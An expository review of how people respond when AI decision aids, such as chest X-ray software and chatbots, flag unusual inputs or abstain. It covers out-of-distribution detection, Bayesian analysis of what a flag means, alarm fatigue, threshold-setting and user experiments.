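# How people respond when an AI aid flags an unusual input or declines to answer

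## What a warning or an abstention is, and what it is meant to do

An AI decision aid is a program that offers a prediction or an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Radiologists use such aids to look for disease on X-rays, and many people ask chatbots everyday questions. An aid's past accuracy is a good guide only for cases that resemble its training data. For other cases, designers have two main options. The aid can show its output with a warning, or it can give no output. Whether either option helps depends on what the person does next.

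### An adult's model and a child's scan

Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran a commercial program on 2,273 chest X-rays of children at a South Korean hospital. Its maker had developed it only on adult X-rays and intended it for patients aged 19 and over. One X-ray showed the normal chest of a four-month-old girl. The program marked her thymus, a gland that is large in infants and shrinks with age, as diseased lung, with an abnormality score of 88%.

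A classifier can be wrong with high confidence because it learns only what separates the categories in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The model has no label for "neither", so it may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane shares a feature that the model uses to recognize that animal. Models trained on adults can make a similar mistake with children, whose hearts take up more of the chest. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) used four collections of adult images to train models to spot enlarged hearts, then ran the models on healthy children under 11. The younger the child, the more often the models gave a false alarm.

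Newer models still have this problem. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026, *From Adults to Children*) adapted eight image models to adult chest X-rays and tested them on adults and children. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The best models scored about 92% on adults and just under 80% on children, and all eight did worse on children. The adult and child X-rays came from different collections, so age may not explain the whole drop.

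### From an unfamiliar input to a flag

Engineers call an input unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. An OOD detector scores how much each input differs from that data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe a detector they built for medical images. Its steps are typical.

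A neural network that sorts adult X-rays into healthy and abnormal turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features. The average of these lists over all the training images, call it m, stands for a typical adult X-ray. For a new image with features x, the detector computes how far x lies from m. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training features. Its effect is that a deviation counts for more in a direction in which adult X-rays hardly vary. (The team also tried a measure based on the angle between the two lists, which mostly did a little better on X-rays.) Then comes the threshold, the score beyond which the system reacts. Zamzmi and colleagues worked out the average score of the training images and flagged any new image whose score lay more than three standard deviations from it.

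With limits set on adults, this detector flagged 89.4% of children's X-rays and let 89.1% of adults' X-rays pass. About one ordinary adult scan in nine was flagged, which is a lot in a department that sees few children. The detector missed some children because the set included patients up to age 18, and an older teenager's chest looks much like an adult's. A limit of two standard deviations would catch more children but also flag more adults.

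The same score beyond the threshold can trigger either a flag or an abstention. A *flag* is a message about a single case saying that the input is unusual or the output doubtful, with the output still on the screen. In an *abstention*, the system gives no output for the case and displays a message saying so.

A simpler kind of detector uses the model's own output instead of distances. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) takes the highest probability a classifier gives any label and treats a low value as a sign of trouble. This value tended to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones or out-of-distribution inputs, though the probability alone is a poor guide to how much to trust a prediction. A detector that used only this number would probably have let the girl's scan through at 88%. Li and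 colleagues argue that a low probability measures doubt about which known label fits, but the detector should measure whether any of them fits. Distance-based detectors can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.537).

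### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A detector of this kind flags unfamiliar inputs, but the radiologist cares about wrong outputs, and the two overlap only in part. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the output and Ω(x) the truth, and show how much this set can differ from the training distribution. One of their image classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and still right on 80.4% when they brightened the pictures by a factor of two. A detector that rejected every brightened picture as out-of-distribution and accepted every ordinary one would discard about four right answers for each wrong one it caught, and would miss the errors on 6.3% of ordinary pictures. For these reasons *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*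 (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

Shin and colleagues' study of children shows the same mismatch. The software also analyzed a scan of a 17-month-old boy, who was as far outside its intended use as the girl, and correctly found his pneumonia with a score of 91%. Excluding findings of an enlarged heart and counting partly right results as right, it was wrong on 238 of the 2,273 scans, or about one in ten. A perfect detector of children would therefore have raised more than eight *false flags*, meaning flags on outputs that were right, for every wrong output it marked. But about one scan in four was wrong among children aged two or under, compared with about one in thirty among older children. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest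 x-ray diagnosis*, later tested the same maker's software on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14 and measured an AUROC of 0.94. Flagging only infants would be much more useful than flagging all children.

The opposite failure is the *miss*, a wrong output without a flag. If the software overlooks pneumonia in an adult with an ordinary chest, that is a miss, and no measure of unfamiliarity will detect it.

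### Four designs

Suppose the detector does its work and the girl's scan lands above the threshold. The radiologist might meet any of these:

- Output with a flag. The 88% mark appears, with a message that this image is unlike those behind the software.
- Abstention with a message. No mark appears, and a line of text explains that the software offers no opinion on this scan.
- Silent withholding. No mark appears, and no text either.
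- A general disclaimer. The mark appears, and so does a standing notice that the software is for adults or can make mistakes, the same on every scan.

A flag leaves a wrong number in view, and the radiologist may give it some weight despite the message. An abstention removes the number, but it would also remove the boy's 91%, which was right. Silent withholding is the riskiest for this product. The software marks a region only when the score exceeds 15%, so 1,840 of the 2,273 scans came back with no mark, and a radiologist would reasonably take an unmarked scan to mean that the software found nothing. A scan on which it withheld its findings would look the same. The disclaimer is identical on every scan, so it doesn't help anyone decide which scans to look at twice.

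In *selective prediction*, a model answers only the cases on which it is judged reliable and abstains on the rest. Many authors call this *deferral* when the case then goes to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, describe the usual mechanism, in which each prediction gets a reliability score and the system hides the unreliable ones. The score can draw on factors such as how unfamiliar the case is and how inaccurate the model has been on similar cases. A model can also abstain on only some of its estimates for a patient. In their setting, the model estimates the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease separately, so it can show two estimates and replace the third with "the model defers to you".

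What users are told about abstention matters, as does the rule behind it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) separates the abstention policy, which determines when the system withholds advice, from the regime users meet, which includes the explanation they get and their experience of a system that sometimes gives no advice. Two products could therefore use the same policy but seem very different to users.

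### When a language model does not answer

A chatbot may give no answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because its developer does not want it to help with a harmful request. Writers use "refusal" for both. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, apply it to cases of missing or conflicting information, which are abstentions in the sense used here. It is better to keep "refusal" for the safety case, because an abstention means that an answer would have been unreliable, while a safety refusal reflects the developer's rules and the withheld answer might have been accurate. People's annoyance at safety refusals is therefore weak evidence about how they would respond to an abstention.

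According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), abstaining for lack of knowledge involves two tasks. A model has to avoid giving wrong answers, and it has to avoid answering questions that have no answer, such as those with a false premise. A knee scan sent to a pneumonia model is the X-ray equivalent of an unanswerable question. A single threshold on answer uncertainty does not capture both tasks. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested the second task with more than 60,000 invented terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six widely used open models, none newer than 2025, treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant.

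Current models vary a lot in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions across business, law, health and other fields. Among the questions a model does not get right, it measures the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. In October 2026 the lowest share was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% right, but its net score of 46 implies wrong answers on about 22% of all questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. So knowing more and abstaining well are separate skills. Models can also abstain too much. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it attempted, but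 declined more than half of the answerable questions.

### Hopes and fears

Nobody can check every output closely, so a warning is meant to direct *scrutiny* to the cases that need it. Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking an output, including the time spent, the further evidence sought and the willingness to override it. If the warning works, the user checks the girl's 88% closely and reads the next adult's scan at normal speed. This should reduce *over-reliance*, which is accepting a wrong output, without increasing *under-reliance*, which is rejecting a right one. Abstention goes further by giving the user no output to over-rely on. It may also save effort. Wolczynski and colleagues expected that confident users would be relieved to get less advice, since they have to weigh each piece against their own view.

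The best-known concern is *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many of them, especially false or repeated ones. A radiologist who has checked the software's answers for eight flagged children and found them all correct may not check the ninth.

Another concern is that when some outputs carry warnings, people may believe the others more than they would if there were no warnings at all, because the others seem to have passed a test. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. Nahar and colleagues looked for a similar effect in chatbots, asking whether occasional abstentions make the remaining answers seem more careful. The extra trust is welcome if the remaining answers deserve it, but it is dangerous for the adult with the overlooked pneumonia.

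A person may take an abstention as a hint about the answer. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees estimates for two other diseases but none for pneumonia may conclude that the patient does not have pneumonia. Or the doctor may conclude that the case is hard and reason differently as a result.

### How studies measure the response

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, but it counts all errors equally. If a message leads a doctor to make five fewer false diagnoses of pneumonia but miss five more real cases, accuracy stays the same, though missing a real case is usually worse for the patient. Medical studies therefore often report missed and false findings separately.

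Agreement with the AI's advice also needs to be measured separately for right and wrong advice. A warning that makes people follow all advice less will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and a single agreement rate can't show whether people have become more discerning or just more suspicious. Some experiments have no right or wrong advice to compare, and report only how often people accept the advice. Time per case is a rough sign of scrutiny, although people may also decide slowly because they are confused. Ratings of difficulty, satisfaction or perceived accuracy are easy to collect but are weaker evidence of how people behave. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

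To tell whether an abstention helps, researchers need a baseline for how the same kind of person decides the same kind of case without AI. Much of the literature has taken a shortcut in establishing that baseline.

### The assumption that people decide as if there were no AI

Researchers often estimate the value of selective prediction by simulation. They collect the decisions that doctors made unaided and the model's outputs on the same cases. Wherever the model would have abstained, they fill in the unaided decision. If the model answers a share c of the cases, the estimate for the team is

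team accuracy = c × A + (1 − c) × H,

where A is accuracy on the answered cases and H is the doctors' unaided accuracy on the withheld ones. Suppose the model answers 80 scans in 100, with 95% accuracy on those, and radiologists alone get 85% of the other 20 right. The simulation gives 93 right out of 100.

The weak point is H, which comes from people who had no AI but is applied to people who have just learned that an AI withheld its output. Jabbour and colleagues name three research teams that rest estimates on this assumption, among them Farzaneh and colleagues, who studied the diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome in 2023. If the message lowered accuracy on the withheld scans from 85% to 75%, the true figure in the example would be 91%, and a simulation would not detect the loss. The message could also help by prompting more care. Either way, it gives people information about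 the case, and there is no particular reason to expect them to ignore it. When Jabbour and colleagues tested such a message with 259 clinicians, those who saw it left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians with no AI did.

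## Theory: what a flag, and its absence, should tell a rational user

People can reasonably decide differently when an aid flags a case. Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much a flag, or its absence, should change their judgment.

### Ten thousand cases

In a hypothetical example, an AI aid handles 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are unusual. It is wrong on 40% of the unusual cases and 5% of the ordinary ones, which makes 400 + 450 = 850 wrong outputs, or 8.5% of all cases. Its OOD detector flags 80% of the unusual cases and 10% of the ordinary ones, so it is slightly weaker than the X-ray detector that Zamzmi and colleagues built. We also assume that within each group, the detector flags right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

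| Group | Cases | Wrong outputs | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual, flagged | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Ordinary, flagged | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Unusual, not flagged | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Ordinary, not flagged | 8,100 | 405 | 5% |

The detector raises 1,700 flags, and 47% of them mark unusual inputs. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged output is wrong:

P(wrong | flag) = P(flag | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(flag) = 0.429 × 0.085 / 0.17 = 21.5%.

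Nearly four in five flags are false. A flag still matters, because a flagged case is two and a half times as likely as the average case to contain an error. The 8,300 cases without a flag have an error rate of 5.8%, about a third below the average, but they are so numerous that they contain 485 of the 850 errors, or 57%.

A better detector would make little difference to this. If a perfect one flagged the 1,000 unusual cases and nothing else, 40% of the flagged cases would be errors. The 450 errors on ordinary cases, more than half of all errors, would still be unflagged.

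Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for judging how well a person or device tells signals from noise, quantifies the gap. Its measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero is no better than guessing. The detector in the example has a d′ of 2.1 for unusual inputs but only 0.9 for wrong outputs, which are what the user cares about.

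### Why most warnings of rare events are false

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that even a sensitive crash-warning device with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming, because crashes are so rare. Drivers dislike false warnings, so the device becomes less effective. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley) attributes some people's neglect of automation to designers who ignored the base rate (how common the event is) when they traded false alarms against misses. In computer security, the rarity of real attacks is still a main cause of alert fatigue, two decades after Axelsson formalized the point, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

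Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give a simple case. An airport scanner recognizes 95% of threats and stays quiet for 95% of harmless bags, and one bag in a hundred holds a threat. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real threat is

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%.

The same effect makes the meaning of a flag depend on how common unusual cases are. In a hospital where only 1% of cases are unusual, the detector from the example would raise 1,070 flags, and the AI would be wrong in 7.6% of the flagged cases, compared with 5.4% of all cases. A radiologist there would have little reason to react to a flag. In a hospital where half the cases are unusual, 36% of flagged outputs would be wrong with the same detector and AI.

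A vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector catches 80% of unusual inputs, that 47% of its flags mark unusual inputs, or that 21.5% of flagged outputs are wrong. Du and colleagues argue that a user can act directly on the chance that an alert signals a real problem, but must combine a hit rate with the base rate before it is useful, which people find very hard. In their experiment, participants given the directly usable figures scored better. The message should therefore give a radiologist the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 21.5%, but that share has to be calculated from the hospital's own cases because the vendor's mix of patients may differ.

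### How much more suspicious a user should be

A person checking an AI also has an impression of their own, and overrides the output when the evidence against it seems strong enough. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work out how an alert should move that cutoff. They measure evidence as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if there were a problem than if there were none. Without an aid, the best cutoff is

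β* = U × (1 − P) / P,

where P is the chance of a problem and U is the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss. An alert multiplies this cutoff by P(alert | no problem) / P(alert | problem). If no alert comes, the multiplier is P(no alert | no problem) / P(no alert | problem).

In the 10,000 cases, "a problem" means a wrong output. The detector flags 14.6% of right outputs and 42.9% of wrong ones. After a flag, the multiplier is therefore 0.34, so the user should need only about a third as much evidence to override the output as they would without the detector. When there is no flag, the multiplier is 1.5, so they should need about 50% more evidence than they would without the detector.

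Suppose a user working without flags overrides 30% of the AI's wrong outputs and, by mistake, 5% of its right ones. If this user shifts the cutoff exactly as the formula requires, and their impressions are independent of the detector's score, they will catch 67% of the flagged errors and 19% of the unflagged ones. They examine each case as carefully as before, yet catch about 336 errors instead of 255, but also overturn about 50 more right outputs. So when people in an experiment catch fewer errors on unflagged cases, carelessness is only one explanation, because this user's catch rate on those cases should also fall, from 30% to 19%.

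These gains are close to a ceiling, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the aid draw on unrelated information and that the person weighs the aid perfectly. Even then, the benefit is often small. A person and an aid with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together, while an aid with a d′ of 0.5 lifts the same person only to 1.08. Someone who trusts the weaker aid too much can do worse than they would alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to move their cutoff too little for good aids but also reacted to worthless ones.

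### When the extra checking pays for the lost checking

Designers also hope that a flag will make people look harder, an effect the formula leaves out. Meyer and Kuchar mention one experiment whose data suggested that people might tell signals from noise better when an alert was present, perhaps because they paid more attention.

It is easier to see what is at stake by working with catch rates directly. Without flags, people who catch 30% of errors catch 255 of the 850. Suppose that flags raise the rate to 60% on flagged cases. That yields 219 of the 365 errors there. If people go on catching 30% of the unflagged errors, the total rises to about 365. If they grow more relaxed about cases without a flag, the gain shrinks, and it disappears when

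219 + 485u = 255, or u = 7.4%,

where u is the catch rate on unflagged cases. So the flags survive a good deal of relaxation. Even if the rate on unflagged cases fell to 20%, people would catch 316 errors. The flags do harm only if people almost stop checking the cases that carry none.

However, the result depends heavily on the 60%. If flags raise the catch rate only to 45%, the break-even point is 19%, and a moderate loss of vigilance would wipe out the gain. The result also depends on the share of errors that are flagged, here 43%. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) estimated, from the effect sizes in its experiments with news headlines, that warnings would do net harm if fewer than a third of false headlines received one.

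Catch rates also leave out the 1,335 correct outputs that carry a flag. If people still catch 30% of unflagged errors, the flags prevent about 110 errors. But if the flags also led people to overturn an extra 8% of those correct outputs, about as many correct answers would be lost.

### Where to set the threshold

All of this can go into a rule for a single case. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, and q the chance that extra scrutiny catches an error that would otherwise slip through. L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of checking. If the output is right, scrutiny may lead the person to overturn it, and h is the expected loss from that. Flagging gains p·q·L on average and costs c + (1 − p)·h, so the system should flag when

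p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·h.

Solving for p gives the lowest error rate at which a flag is worthwhile:

p > (c + h) / (q·L + h).

Suppose one check costs 1 unit, a missed error costs 50, and h is 0.5. If flags raise the catch rate from 30% to 60%, then q is 0.3 and the cutoff is 1.5 / 15.5, or 9.7%. The unusual cases have an error rate of 40%, far above the cutoff, and the ordinary ones have a rate of 5%, below it. Since the detector can't separate the two groups cleanly, the designer has to find the score at which the error rate passes 9.7%. The average error rate across all flagged cases can't identify that score, because it can be well above 9.7% even when the rate among the few hundred lowest-scoring flagged cases is below it.

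Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, similarly compare three settings of a device that warns bus drivers of pedestrians. They suppose that a driver meets 10 real threats in 100 miles. The strictest setting misses two of the threats and gives two false alarms, the middle setting misses one and gives three false alarms, and the loosest misses almost none but gives 20 false alarms. They assume that a driver hits the pedestrian in 10% of misses and 0.1% of correct warnings, that 1% of false alarms lead to a collision, and that each collision costs $2 million. The expected costs are $456,000, $278,000 and $439,800 respectively. The loosest setting costs only slightly less than the strictest, although it removes nearly every miss.

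Nadler and colleagues expect drivers' responses to change with the mix of hits, misses and false alarms. If they didn't, they point out, the best threshold would be easy to find. In the rule above, q therefore depends on how many flags people see. *RADAMS* (2021), a mathematical model of security staff whom an attacker floods with alerts, includes such an effect. In the model, staff work efficiently up to some number of alerts and less efficiently beyond it. That number is higher for senior staff and for simple alerts. If every alert is complex, efficiency falls from the first one on.

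Once q depends on the number of flags, each new flag does a little damage to all the others. If q drops by s with every extra flag, and E wrong outputs already carry flags, the new flag costs a further s·L·E, and the rule becomes

p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·h + s·L·E.

If q drops by half a percentage point for every 100 flags, then at 1,700 flags, 365 of them on wrong outputs, the additional cost is 0.9, nearly as much as the check. This raises the cutoff for p from 9.7% to 15.6%.

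The table compares three thresholds for the same detector, and q is 0.3 at the middle one. The net benefit is in units of one check.

| Setting | Flags | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Net benefit if q is constant | Net benefit if q falls with more flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict (flags 60% of unusual cases, 3% of ordinary) | 870 | 29% | 2,620 | 3,150 |
| Middle (80% and 10%) | 1,700 | 21.5% | 3,110 | 3,110 |
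| Loose (95% and 30%) | 3,650 | 14% | 2,510 | about 0 |

The middle setting is best if q is constant. If q falls, the strict setting is slightly better, and the loose setting has no value even though it flags the most errors. The strict setting drops 830 of the middle setting's flags, 13% of which marked wrong outputs. Those flags are worth keeping if q is constant, when the cutoff is 9.7%, but not if q falls, when the cutoff is 15.6%.

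The numbers in the last column depend on an invented rate of decline, and the real rate is the hardest quantity in the rule to measure. It covers two kinds of failure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* treats them separately, as the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision and the drop in their accuracy over a shift. A designer who logs only whether people opened the flagged case would catch the first and miss the second.

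Another approach is to limit false alarms to a rate people can bear, then catch as many real hazards as that limit allows, without assigning a weight to each kind of error. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for warnings of hazards that cameras cannot see. The designer can set the limit in false alarms per hour, which is easier to discuss with users than the harm from a missed error. With a limit of 700 false flags per 10,000 cases, only the strict setting in the table would qualify. Someone still has to find out how many false alarms people can bear, which is the question about q in simpler units.

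Some false flags may also do less harm than others. Of the 1,335 in the example, 480 mark inputs that really are unusual, and a radiologist who sees a child's chest will understand why the flag appeared. The other 855 mark ordinary cases for no visible reason. Nadler and colleagues make the same distinction for drivers. They count warnings with an understandable cause as closer to hits than to false alarms, because such warnings damaged trust less in the studies they review. If the same holds for AI aids, including the reason in the message ("patient younger than those in the training data") should slow the fall in q.

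### What a missing flag means

Pennycook and colleagues explain the implied truth effect with a Bayesian model of someone reading a news headline. The reader has some prior belief that the headline is true, doesn't know whether fact-checkers have looked at it, and allows for their mistakes.

The reasoning takes only a few steps. Let k be the chance that fact-checkers looked at the headline and e the chance that they got it wrong if they did. A true headline lacks a warning unless they looked and erred, so the chance is 1 − k·e. A false headline lacks a warning if they never looked, or looked and erred, and the chance of that is 1 − k·(1 − e). Provided that fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, a true headline is more likely to lack a warning than a false one. The missing warning therefore multiplies the reader's odds that the headline is true by

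(1 − k·e) / (1 − k·(1 − e)),

which is greater than one. The prior sets only the starting point, so belief rises for a trusting reader and a sceptical one alike. Suppose the reader starts at 50% and thinks that fact-checkers err 5% of the time. If they check a quarter of headlines, belief should rise to 56%. If they check three-quarters, it should rise to 77%.

The model also suggests that fact-checkers can remove this effect by marking the true headlines they have checked as well as the false ones. A headline with no mark must then be one that they never checked. The chance of that is 1 − k for true and false headlines alike, so the ratio is one and the reader has no reason to change their belief. The effect disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues added such marks in an experiment.

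An AI aid is different because its detector examines every case, and the user's uncertainty is about what the detector checks for. When no flag appears, someone who knows that the detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, and knows its rates, should lower their estimate of the chance of an error from 8.5% to 5.8%. Someone who thinks the answer itself passed a check that is 95% accurate will lower it to 0.5%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the second underestimates the chance of an error by a factor of twelve. A message explaining what the detector checks could therefore help more than general advice to stay alert.

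It is not obvious how to copy the remedy. An OOD detector can only show that an input is familiar, so a green mark on the other 8,300 cases would tell users no more than the absence of a flag does, and could encourage the mistaken reading. The equivalent of a "verified" mark would go on outputs that a second radiologist or a later test had confirmed. Users could then see how few of the unflagged outputs anyone had checked.

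### When hiding the output is better

A perfectly rational user never does worse, on average, by seeing an additional output, because they can give it the weight it deserves, which may be none. For such a user, a flag is always at least as good as an abstention, so the case for abstention has to rest on errors in how people use the output. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies one such error, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts they have already taken into account.

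In their model, a person estimates some quantity from a number of clues. The AI has clues of its own and reports their average. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate the AI is in general but counts the shared clues twice. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand (one divided by its variance), τ_H the precision of the person's own information, and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected squared error is 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone, and with the AI it is

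1 / T + 2·λ·τ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 1/T is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. Adding a weak AI lowers the error by roughly τ_A / (τ₀ + τ_H)² through the extra information, but the penalty raises it by roughly 2λ times as much. The AI therefore always helps when λ is below one-half. When λ is above one-half, the AI helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)·(2λ − 1), and the person would do better not to see a weaker AI.

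Suppose a doctor has ten equally useful clues, and general knowledge worth another ten. The AI has five clues, four of which the doctor also has, so λ is 0.8. If ten clues have a precision of 1, the doctor's expected error without the AI is 0.500. Using the AI perfectly would reduce it to 0.493, but counting the shared clues twice would raise it to 0.528. The possible gain is about 1.5% and the actual loss is nearly 6%, so it would be best to hide the AI's output from a doctor who double-counts. The AI would need more than twelve clues before this doctor did better with it than without it, and by then the AI alone would do better still.

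An AI reading the same X-ray as a radiologist could easily have an overlap λ above one-half. The radiologist also knows the patient's history, but that doesn't reduce λ, which measures only how much of the AI's evidence is redundant. The AI is also weak on unusual inputs, and under the model, withholding is better when high overlap and a weak AI occur together.

In the model, the person knows the AI's true precision, but a radiologist looking at an unusual scan will overrate the AI unless they know it is weak on that scan. A flag can correct this, but the radiologist may still double-count the evidence they share with the AI. Abstention prevents both mistakes, but the radiologist also loses the one piece of new information the AI had.

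The model compares showing the AI's output throughout a whole field of work with not showing it at all, so applying the model case by case is an extrapolation. It also assumes that users infer nothing from a hidden output, though they may take an abstention as a hint. Amin and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the penalty, such as training AI systems to predict what people miss, or designing displays that separate new evidence from shared evidence. They leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work, so a designer can't look up whether the overlap between radiologists and an X-ray model is above or below one-half.

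## Experiments that flag unusual inputs and still show the prediction

Flagging an unusual input while still showing the AI's output can help only if people would otherwise overlook the unusual case or correct for it badly. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases than for ordinary ones, even though the model did worse on the out-of-distribution cases.

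### One correction for every case

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjust an AI's predictions. Ideally, people would adjust predictions more for cases unlike the AI's training data ("outliers") than for cases like it ("inliers"). The researchers expected people to adjust both by about the same amount, which they call *naive adjusting*.

Suppose an AI overprices ordinary apartments by $10,000 and unusual ones by $90,000. Someone who takes $50,000 off every price ends up $40,000 too low on the ordinary apartments and $40,000 too high on the unusual ones. If the two kinds are equally common, these errors cancel out, and a manager who checks only whether the final prices are too high or too low on average would find nothing wrong.

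In an online experiment, people who saw a mix of inliers and outliers strayed 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than people who saw only inliers or only outliers. People seem to struggle more with judging how much to trust the AI in each case than with correcting a weak AI. If so, radiologists in a children's hospital might learn to discount a model trained on adults, since every patient is unusual for it. Radiologists in a general department who see a few children a month would have a harder time knowing when to discount it, so a flag would help them more.

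A second experiment added messages. A warning that a case's feature values were outliers cut people's deviation from the optimal prediction by 35% on average. An *endorsement*, a message that the feature values were inliers, cut it by 28%, and the two together cut it by 49%. If people without messages deviated as much here as the mixed group did in the first experiment, people with both messages would still deviate 24% to 41% more than people who see only one kind of case. The messages would then remove about four-fifths of the extra deviation caused by mixing cases.

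Warnings and endorsements together did clearly better than warnings alone. This is a little surprising, since a user who knows the rule can already infer from a missing warning that a case is familiar. People apparently didn't make full use of a missing warning, or forgot about it, which is a practical reason to consider marking familiar inputs.

The gain depends on the AI rarely needing correction on familiar inputs. When the AI makes many errors on familiar inputs, as in the hypothetical 10,000 cases, users may accept them if they treat an endorsement like a "true" tag on a news headline, which vouches for the content.

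The averages also don't show whether people improved on ordinary cases, unusual ones or both. In the apartment example, a warning should help on both, because someone who can tell them apart can take less off the ordinary prices and more off the unusual ones. General suspicion would help only on the unusual ones.

The third experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* tested "fringeliers", cases with features only marginally outside the range of the training data. A system with a single threshold gives an apartment slightly larger than any in the training data the same warning as one three times the size, though the AI is probably almost as good on the slightly larger one as on ordinary apartments. People who react equally to both would be adjusting naively again, this time among the flagged cases. The warnings and endorsements still worked when such cases were included. This is reassuring for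 designers who can't set the threshold exactly, although it doesn't tell them the best threshold.

### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, came to flags indirectly. They wanted to know whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Their participants, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with the help of a simple model:

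price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants saw how this formula produced the price, and others saw only the price. The researchers could tell from the formula where the model was weak, because it sets no limit on the value that extra bathrooms add. One apartment they invented had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

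In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected its prices for odd apartments less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted the first group from the odd layout. The second experiment also had a group with no model. On one odd apartment, this group's estimates were more accurate than those of people who saw the model's price, and both groups were more accurate than the model. So the people with the model noticed that something was wrong, but its price still moved their estimates part of the way towards its mistake.

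The fourth experiment added a flag. Its 800 new participants saw eight test apartments, two of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. For those two, half the participants saw a red line reading "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and a second line asking them to take this into consideration. People who saw the message moved further from the model's inflated price on both apartments. The test statistics imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest for such a blunt message. The message also removed most of the harm from showing the formula. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected less, but with it the difference was no longer significant.

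This is good evidence that a flag can restore attention to something people could have seen for themselves, but weaker evidence that it made their estimates more accurate, because the apartments were invented and had no selling price. The researchers measured how far people's estimates moved from the model's and assumed, reasonably, that moving down was an improvement. They also wrote the message knowing exactly where the model went wrong. An OOD detector for X-rays usually produces only a score, which is harder to turn into a specific message like the one about bathrooms.

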